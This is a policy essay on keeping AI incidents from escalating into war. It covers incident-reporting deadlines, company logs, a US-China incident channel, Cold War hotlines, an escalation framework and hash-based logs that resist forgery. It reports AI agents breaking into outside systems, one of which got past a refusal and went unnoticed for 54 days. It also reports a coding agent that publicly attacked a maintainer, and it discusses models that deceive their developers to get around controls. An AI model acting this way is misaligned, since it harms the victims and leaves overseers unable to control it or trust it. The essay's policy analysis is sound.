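Lawmakers can slow a government down. In August 2013, eight days after a chemical attack near Damascus, British MPs voted by 285 to 272 against a motion that opened the way to military action. Many of them remembered the false intelligence about Iraq. Britain stayed out. The United States then delayed its own strikes and eventually accepted a deal in which Syria agreed to surrender its chemical weapons.

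The Gulf of Tonkin vote in 1964 shows how this check can fail. On 4 August, the US Navy reported a second North Vietnamese attack on its ships, which almost certainly never happened. American aircraft bombed North Vietnam the next day. Congress then gave President Johnson broad authority to use force, by 416 votes to 0 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. Its members had heard the administration's account but had not seen the conflicting intercepts.

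A vote is also too slow for an operation such as boarding a ship. American law requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, which may keep a clash from growing but cannot prevent the first shot. For quick operations, the useful check is to require that an officer outside the planning team see the original evidence before anyone gives the order.

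An average score across these capacities would be misleading. If a country has four independent chances to stop a mistaken escalation and each works half the time, about 6% of mistaken escalations get through. If one works 95% of the time and the other three work 35% of the time, the average is still 50%, but only about 1.4% get through.

### What AI developers have to report

Good investigators may still fail if only the developer can know that its agent was responsible. If the developer reported the incident promptly, the victim's government could learn that it is not under attack, and the developer's own government could answer truthfully when a rival asks. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments set up such reporting.

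The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for these reports. California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and sets its own deadlines, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027.

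| Rules | Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
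| New York, from 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |

The deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident or its model's part in it, but they apply only to the four kinds of critical safety incident that California recognises. LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that the Hugging Face break-in did not fit three of them, in one case because the definition requires catastrophic harm, such as $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind involves a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. LawAI doubted that the break-in met every part of that definition. State officials said that the break-in fell below the reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

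The break-in would probably have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's code, but it is debatable how far European duties extend to a model in an internal test or to victims outside Europe.

If these rules had applied, some of the 2026 disclosures would have been in time and others would not:

- OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in a day after discovering it. A public statement is not a report to a regulator, but OpenAI could evidently have met a deadline of two days or more.
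- OpenAI took 30 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after discovering it, twice as long as California's limit and six times the European limit for cybersecurity breaches.
- Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins up to four months after they happened. Whether that was late depends on when the company discovered them.

A shorter reporting deadline would have helped Australia only partly, because OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach. The government was informed after 84 days. Under a 15-day rule it would have been informed after 69 days, and under a 24-hour rule after 55. Better monitoring would have saved more time than a stricter deadline.

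OpenAI itself has proposed something of this kind. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face case but not agents that customers are already using, which could alarm a foreign government just as much.

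Military incidents are another gap. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, according to a committee analysis for the California Assembly (2025). A mistake like the false ship report would therefore have to become known some other way.

The reports may also not reach everyone who needs them. A California developer sends them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them on to the federal government, but the law doesn't require anyone to tell a foreign victim. Foreign governments will ask the federal government their questions, and it has, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, actively opposed state regulation of advanced AI.

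Developers also have reasons to stay quiet. ARI, an advocacy group that favours stricter rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is small next to the cost of training a leading model. Illinois has gone further by requiring outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

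Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* as a first step that will produce evidence for better laws. Large developers must already send California a summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks they have assessed from using their models internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But Singer and colleagues also say California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

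The EU's cybersecurity rules for essential services are a useful model for reporting AI incidents. They require an operator to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. An AI developer's first notice could also be short, stating which agent was involved, what task it had and whether it was still running. In a crisis, those facts would be more useful on the first day than a complete explanation a month later.

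### Records that companies keep

A developer or a company that runs agents can report only what its systems have recorded. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Australian framework to companies. Its 16 indicators include whether a company gives each agent a verifiable identity, logs its behaviour and can stop it quickly. Investigators also need these identities and logs to trace an agent's break-in to its operator.

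A trial search of 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords found 142 relevant passages. Coverage was strongest where resilience also helps sell products, as with agent identities and security tools. It was weaker on firm limits, duties to shut systems down in an emergency, help for people harmed and incident disclosure. Counting keywords alone would have hidden some of this, since error correction was among the topics with the most matches.

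The trial covered only what one company had published, so the company may follow practices it has not publicly promised. Still, the pattern makes commercial sense, because a company can charge customers for better logs but gains little by announcing that its agent broke into a ministry's systems. This is a good argument for requiring disclosure by law.

### Could resilience make leaders bolder?

A leader whose country can withstand an attack may be more willing to risk one. In the bargaining model, resilience would narrow the range of possible deals, just as robots that lower the cost of war would. If better preparation halved only A's cost of war in the first example, the range would shrink from 0.2 to 0.15. Jackson recommends resilience as a source of national advantage, and a rival could see that as preparation for a confrontation.

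Strategists debated this during the Cold War. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, partly because a side that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Some Americans later worried that Soviet shelters could have the same effect. But in 1978 the CIA judged that Soviet leaders could not be confident enough in their civil defences to accept a higher risk of nuclear attack.

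Israel's experience with Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, is mixed. In 2012 many Israelis credited it with allowing their government to avoid a ground invasion of Gaza. In 2014 Israel had more of these defences but invaded anyway. Critics also say the system made it easier for Israel to live with an unresolved conflict.

The objection applies to some of the five capacities more than others. Labelling sources, tracing an intruder and letting lawmakers see the evidence do not make war less damaging to the country fighting it. Backup power does, but a generator that keeps a hospital open after a software fault offers little protection against months of missile attacks. Fragility is dangerous too, because a government that could not survive a second blow has more reason to strike first.

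In the previous section's event tree, which uses invented numbers, one crisis month a year produced 0.032 expected wars. If resilience halved the chance that a government responds with force, the total would fall to 0.016. Bolder leaders would then have to spend about two and a half months of the year in crisis, instead of one, to bring the risk back to where it started. That is possible for a government that already wants a confrontation, and its neighbours should worry more if it builds shelters than if it hires investigators.

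## What can rival states agree in advance?

A government that has traced an intruder and restored its power supply may still need a rival to believe its account of what went wrong. Confidence-building measures are arrangements between rivals, such as a hotline, that lower the risk of misreading each other. The United States and China announced such a measure for AI in September 2026.

### The US-China incident channel

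Joe Biden and Xi Jinping first agreed to hold AI talks in California in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. People who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). The talks did not continue under the next US president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Both governments became interested again in spring 2026, when they were alarmed by the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model.

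The two sides discussed AI again during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington, and both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The American version, quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The Chinese version, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

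Neither statement gives a start date, defines an incident or lists what each side must report. It was also unclear which agencies would run the system, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). The September dialogue was part of trade talks, but a warning about an AI agent in a radar network would have to reach generals within minutes.

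The next exchange was due in November. Early that month Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries were setting up the channel and expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes what Bessent called a major achievement of the trip, but mentions no separate session of the AI dialogue, no working channel and no signed military memorandum, so the channel may not be operating yet.

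Bessent said that under the Shenzhen agreement humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, but also that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version would allow the coastal battery in the imagined strait to fire two missiles by itself, if that does not count as a major operation. Neither government has explained how the pledge would work or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports a more general appeal from Xi to keep AI under human control.

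Even the stricter version would not have prevented the planned boarding of the Chinese ship, because people made every decision in that case.

### Which incidents would count

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, experts disagreed about what would trigger a warning. The consultant Paul Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country probably would. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the victims of the 2026 break-ins had been Chinese, the United States would have had to give several warnings under Triolo's threshold but probably none under Chan's.

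A low threshold for reporting incidents would give the staff practice. If states use the channel only for catastrophes, the first message may arrive at the height of a crisis from someone the recipients don't know. After a few dozen routine notices, officials on each side would know their counterparts and how often the other side's information had been right.

Each notice would also reveal something about what a country's AI can do or where its defences failed, and Trump does not want to share America's lead with China. Triolo thinks that whether the channel survives tense periods depends on how well it protects sensitive information. He also points out that neither government can pass on what its own companies have not reported, so national reporting rules have to come first.

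### Four proposals from Sisson and Jiang

Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published more detailed proposals shortly before the September summit. Both take part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes the main ones, and the last column of the table adds a difficulty with each.

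| Proposal | What it would do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Human authority (Sisson) | Let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other side's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure | A stray agent can break the rule without anyone deciding to |
| Protected infrastructure (Jiang) | Protect energy, finance and healthcare | Armed forces use the same power grids |
| Shared meaning of "meaningful human control" (Jiang) | Stop the two sides using the same words for different degrees of autonomy | Military procedures are secret |
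| Military hotline for AI incidents (Jiang) | Let one side explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation | The other side may not answer, or may not believe it |

Jiang also wants an explicit ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

Rival states need a shared definition of human control. Suppose an officer approves a list of 500 targets in the morning, and software strikes each one when it finds it. One country might call that human control, while the other requires an officer to approve each strike. A definition specific enough for soldiers to train to might require a named officer to see the evidence for each target and have at least two minutes to refuse. Neither side could inspect the other's command posts to check compliance, but each would know what the other had promised.

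Sisson's rule is useful even though it cannot prevent every accident. A military that took it seriously would not leave an agent running unattended if the agent had tools for attacking nuclear networks. The rule would do less to prevent a private company's agent from entering such a network by accident, unless the government imposed similar limits on the company.

### What states have already declared

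Most existing promises are broad, and the United States and China have seldom made the same ones. None of the documents in the table is legally binding. REAIM, which appears there, is a series of international summits on the responsible military use of AI.

| Document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Joined | Joined |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Launched it | Did not join |
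| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Joined | Did not join |
| Biden and Xi's statement, Lima, November 2024 | Joined | Joined |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not join | Did not join |

The Political Declaration contains the most practical advice. It asks states to train people to recognise automation bias, to test systems for their intended uses, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed it. An early version also asked for human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that passage before other states signed. At the REAIM summit in A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present supported the summit's own declaration, which suggests that REAIM had lost support since Seoul, where about 60 had joined.

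In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. People sometimes exaggerate this agreement, as the Los Angeles Times did in describing it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. The wording still allows AI to determine which radar signals a president hears about.

The UN General Assembly has begun discussing military AI in general, and at a meeting in Geneva in June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, warned that military AI could raise the risk of miscalculation. A separate UN group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 and has a mandate to finish before a treaty review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a binding rule.

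### Hotlines and rules at sea

Older agreements are a better guide to which promises work. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments opened a direct line in 1963. It used teleprinters instead of telephones because written messages gave each side time to translate and think. Operators tested the line every hour.

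The hotline between Washington and Moscow carried one of its most useful messages on 8 June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war. Israeli forces had attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, killing 34 of its crew. The US Navy sent aircraft towards the ship, and Soviet officers watching them might have expected an American attack on Egypt. President Johnson told Moscow that the aircraft were going only to investigate, and Moscow passed this on to Egypt. Johnson had explained the flights before Soviet leaders settled on their own explanation, though nobody can show that they would otherwise have fought.

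Leaders can also use a hotline to lie. In December 1979 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told President Carter over the US-Soviet hotline that Afghanistan's government had invited Soviet troops in, although those troops had just killed the Afghan president.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. They also agreed to report any interference with their missile-warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar agreement between the United States and China would cover an AI agent found in an early-warning network, regardless of who sent it.

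The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, after their warships had repeatedly shadowed and harassed each other. In 1967, an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of one another, signal their intentions and avoid simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at passing ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to review alleged violations, usually without publicity.

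The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement a "quiet success" in 1985, and that year the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s. US-Soviet relations had also improved in the early 1970s, which may explain part of the decline. But the two navies kept meeting under the agreement after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when relations were bad again, so better relations are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The agreement could not stop deliberate contact. In 1988, for example, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right to sail there.

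The United States and China agreed on similar rules for ships in 2014 and for aircraft in 2015, but these have been less successful. In October 2023 the Pentagon reported over 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The Soviet and American navies both operated far from home and wanted to avoid collisions. China objects to American patrols near its coast, so it may see some benefit in making them feel dangerous. Rules about AI agents are more likely to succeed, as the rules with the Soviet Union did, if both countries regard stray agents as a nuisance.

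### Calls that nobody answered

Chinese leaders have repeatedly declined to talk during the first days of a crisis:

- In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Clinton for nearly a week.
- In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft, and the US ambassador struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority.
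- In August 2022 China cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.
- In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, attributes Beijing's silence to how the Chinese system makes decisions. Officials will not speak until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Beijing also sometimes withholds contact as punishment, as it did over Taiwan.

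Written notices would therefore suit AI incidents better than a telephone line, because they need only an acknowledgment, which a duty officer could send without expressing any view. The notice could contain the same basic facts about the agent as a developer's early report to its own government, and leaders in Beijing could read them while deciding what to say.

The notice also has to reach the people who will see the alarming signal. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile. President Yeltsin's aides activated the case he would have used to authorise a nuclear strike.

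### An incidents agreement for autonomous machines

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. They were mainly concerned with uncrewed ships and aircraft, which may confuse a rival even when they work as designed. States would agree on rules for encounters and exchange information about how their machines are likely to behave.

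A rule keeping drones several kilometres from warships would have made A's ship less likely to shoot down B's diving drone in the imagined strait. States would find it harder to accept a ban on machines firing first, because the next diving object might be a missile. The most valuable rule would require a person to approve any shot at the source of an attack, which would have stopped B's battery from firing back on its own.

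The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement worked partly because a captain could see where the other ship's guns were pointing. Software settings aren't visible in this way, so rules about distance, speed and signals are easier to enforce than rules about how autonomous a machine may be. Annual meetings between the two states could still help with hidden faults. If one state's officers learned there that the other's ships treated every fast descent by a drone as an attack, they could change their drones' flight paths without revealing how the drones work.

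### Deciding when to involve another country

An incident channel needs staff who can tell which incidents are emergencies. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) offer eight criteria for this, which they checked against the laws in force in April 2026. Applying the criteria in order leads to one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is needed.

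The table applies the criteria to the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal. Gomez and colleagues did not test this case, and some of the answers are debatable.

| Criterion | Question | Medicare break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Was AI a cause? | Yes |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for example as military? | No |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal a model, or did the developer lose control? | Arguably lost control |
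| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? | Probably, with the other break-ins of 2026 |
| 5. Harm | Was there recognised harm, at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Some harm, well below level 4 |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries? | Probably not, since OpenAI could stop the agent |
| 7. Irreversibility | Did permanent damage in one country affect others? | None known |
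| 8. Near miss | Did it reveal a weakness that threatens other systems? | Yes |

The eighth criterion produces an alert. The third would escalate the case immediately if getting past a refusal and going unnoticed for 54 days counts as a loss of control. One test case suggests that the third criterion might not apply. An AI coding agent had publicly attacked a software maintainer who rejected its work, and Gomez and colleagues classified the incident as a loss of control but gave it only an alert. Two governments using this framework would need to agree on what "control" means before an incident, because each would be tempted to interpret it in its own favour afterwards.

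Under the framework, five of the ten test incidents were escalated, two led to an alert and three were discarded. The Chinese-linked espionage campaign GTG-1002 was escalated immediately. The framework worked less well for harms that build up from many small cases, such as psychological harm to chatbot users. Ten cases are a small sample, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might classify them differently.

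Military incidents are the largest gap for anyone trying to prevent war. Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions, but they follow existing laws, many of which leave out military AI, so they discarded a case about Israel's reported use of AI to select targets. They would probably also discard the false report about the Chinese ship at the second step, although it came closer to an armed clash than any of the break-ins did.

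They considered and rejected intent as a criterion because investigators can rarely establish it in the first hours. The World Health Organization's rules also require countries to report certain outbreaks whether they are natural or deliberate. A similar rule would suit the US-China channel well, because a government could report that an AI agent had escaped without first proving why.

### Calling an attack an accident

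If states excuse accidents, a government has a reason to disguise an attack as one. Its rival knows this, and may not believe the government even when an incident really was an accident.

The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows how hard it can be to convince another state of a true explanation. Five American bombs hit the embassy on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said that the CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency nearby and had used outdated maps and databases. It apologised and paid $32.5 million in all, and the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. Beijing never accepted the explanation, because it found it hard to believe that the world's most advanced military could make such a crude mistake. A government that blamed a chatbot would face similar doubts. However, China did not respond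 with force, which shows that a state can reject such an explanation without going to war.

An earlier section described a country that suffered 15 break-ins a year from its rival's territory. The rival's government had ordered nine of them. Over ten years, that makes 90 ordered attacks and 60 accidents. If the rival calls all 150 accidents, the victim learns nothing from the claim, and the chance that any one break-in was an accident stays at 40%.

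Now suppose the rival can open the relevant records to outside inspectors. It does so after 80% of the accidents but only 10% of the attacks, because faking the records is difficult and risky. Inspectors would see records from 48 accidents and nine attacks, so an incident with open records has an 84% chance of being an accident. Without open records, the chance is 13%. An innocent government that keeps its records secret would look more suspicious than it did before inspections existed. This gives it a strong reason to prepare records it can safely show.

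### Evidence that is hard to fake

Many useful steps have to be taken before an incident. For example, a company can use a hash function, a standard cryptographic tool, so that it can later show it did not forge its agent's logs after the event. The function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

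1. Every hour, the company calculates a fingerprint of its agents' logs and deposits it with a body that the rival trusts. The fingerprint reveals nothing about what the agents did.
2. After an incident, the company hands over the log of the agent involved.
3. The rival recalculates the fingerprint. If it matches, the log has not changed since the hour of the deposit.
4. The victim compares the log with its own record of the break-in, command by command, to check that it belongs to the right agent.

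The company can prove that one entry belongs to the set without showing everything else it was doing that hour. To do this, it combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one is left. For a set of a million entries, the proof requires revealing about 20 other fingerprints.

This method proves when a log existed, but not that the log can be trusted. A government planning a disguised attack could give an agent an innocent-looking task likely to lead it to the target. Investigators could test for this by running the same model on the same task in a sealed copy of the system. If the model breaks in during five of 100 runs, an accident is plausible. If it never does, they have grounds for suspicion but no proof, since a model that breaks in during 1% of runs would still have about a 37% chance of not doing so in any of the 100.

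The accused government's next actions are also evidence of its intent. An innocent government has little reason to keep the agent running, so it loses almost nothing by stopping it quickly and returning any stolen data, while an attacker would lose access it had worked to gain. Punishing those responsible is less convincing, as the Belgrade case showed. India dismissed three air force officers after its accidental missile launch of March 2022. A joint investigation would have been more convincing, but India refused Pakistan's request for one.

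States could also agree to pay for the accidents they cause, whether or not they were at fault. A 1972 space treaty already requires this for damage that a country's satellites do on the ground. When a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Moscow eventually paid three million Canadian dollars. Suppose a cyberattack disguised as an accident is worth 10 to the attacker, who has an 80% chance of being believed and loses 30 if caught. The attack is worth 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 4. If the attacker must also pay 8 in compensation when the victim believes it was an accident, the attack is worth 4 − 0.8 × 8 = −2.4, and a rational government would not try it. Governments would also have to pay for genuine accidents, which would encourage them to supervise their companies.

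Compensation will not deter a government that is about to start a war anyway. If it disables a rival's warning radars an hour before a missile strike and calls this an accident, the rival has to believe the lie for only that hour, and no inspection could finish in time. Officials who receive such a message should act on what they can check immediately. They can demand that the other government stop the agent within minutes. Meanwhile, they can disconnect the affected radars and see whether their own satellites detect a launch.
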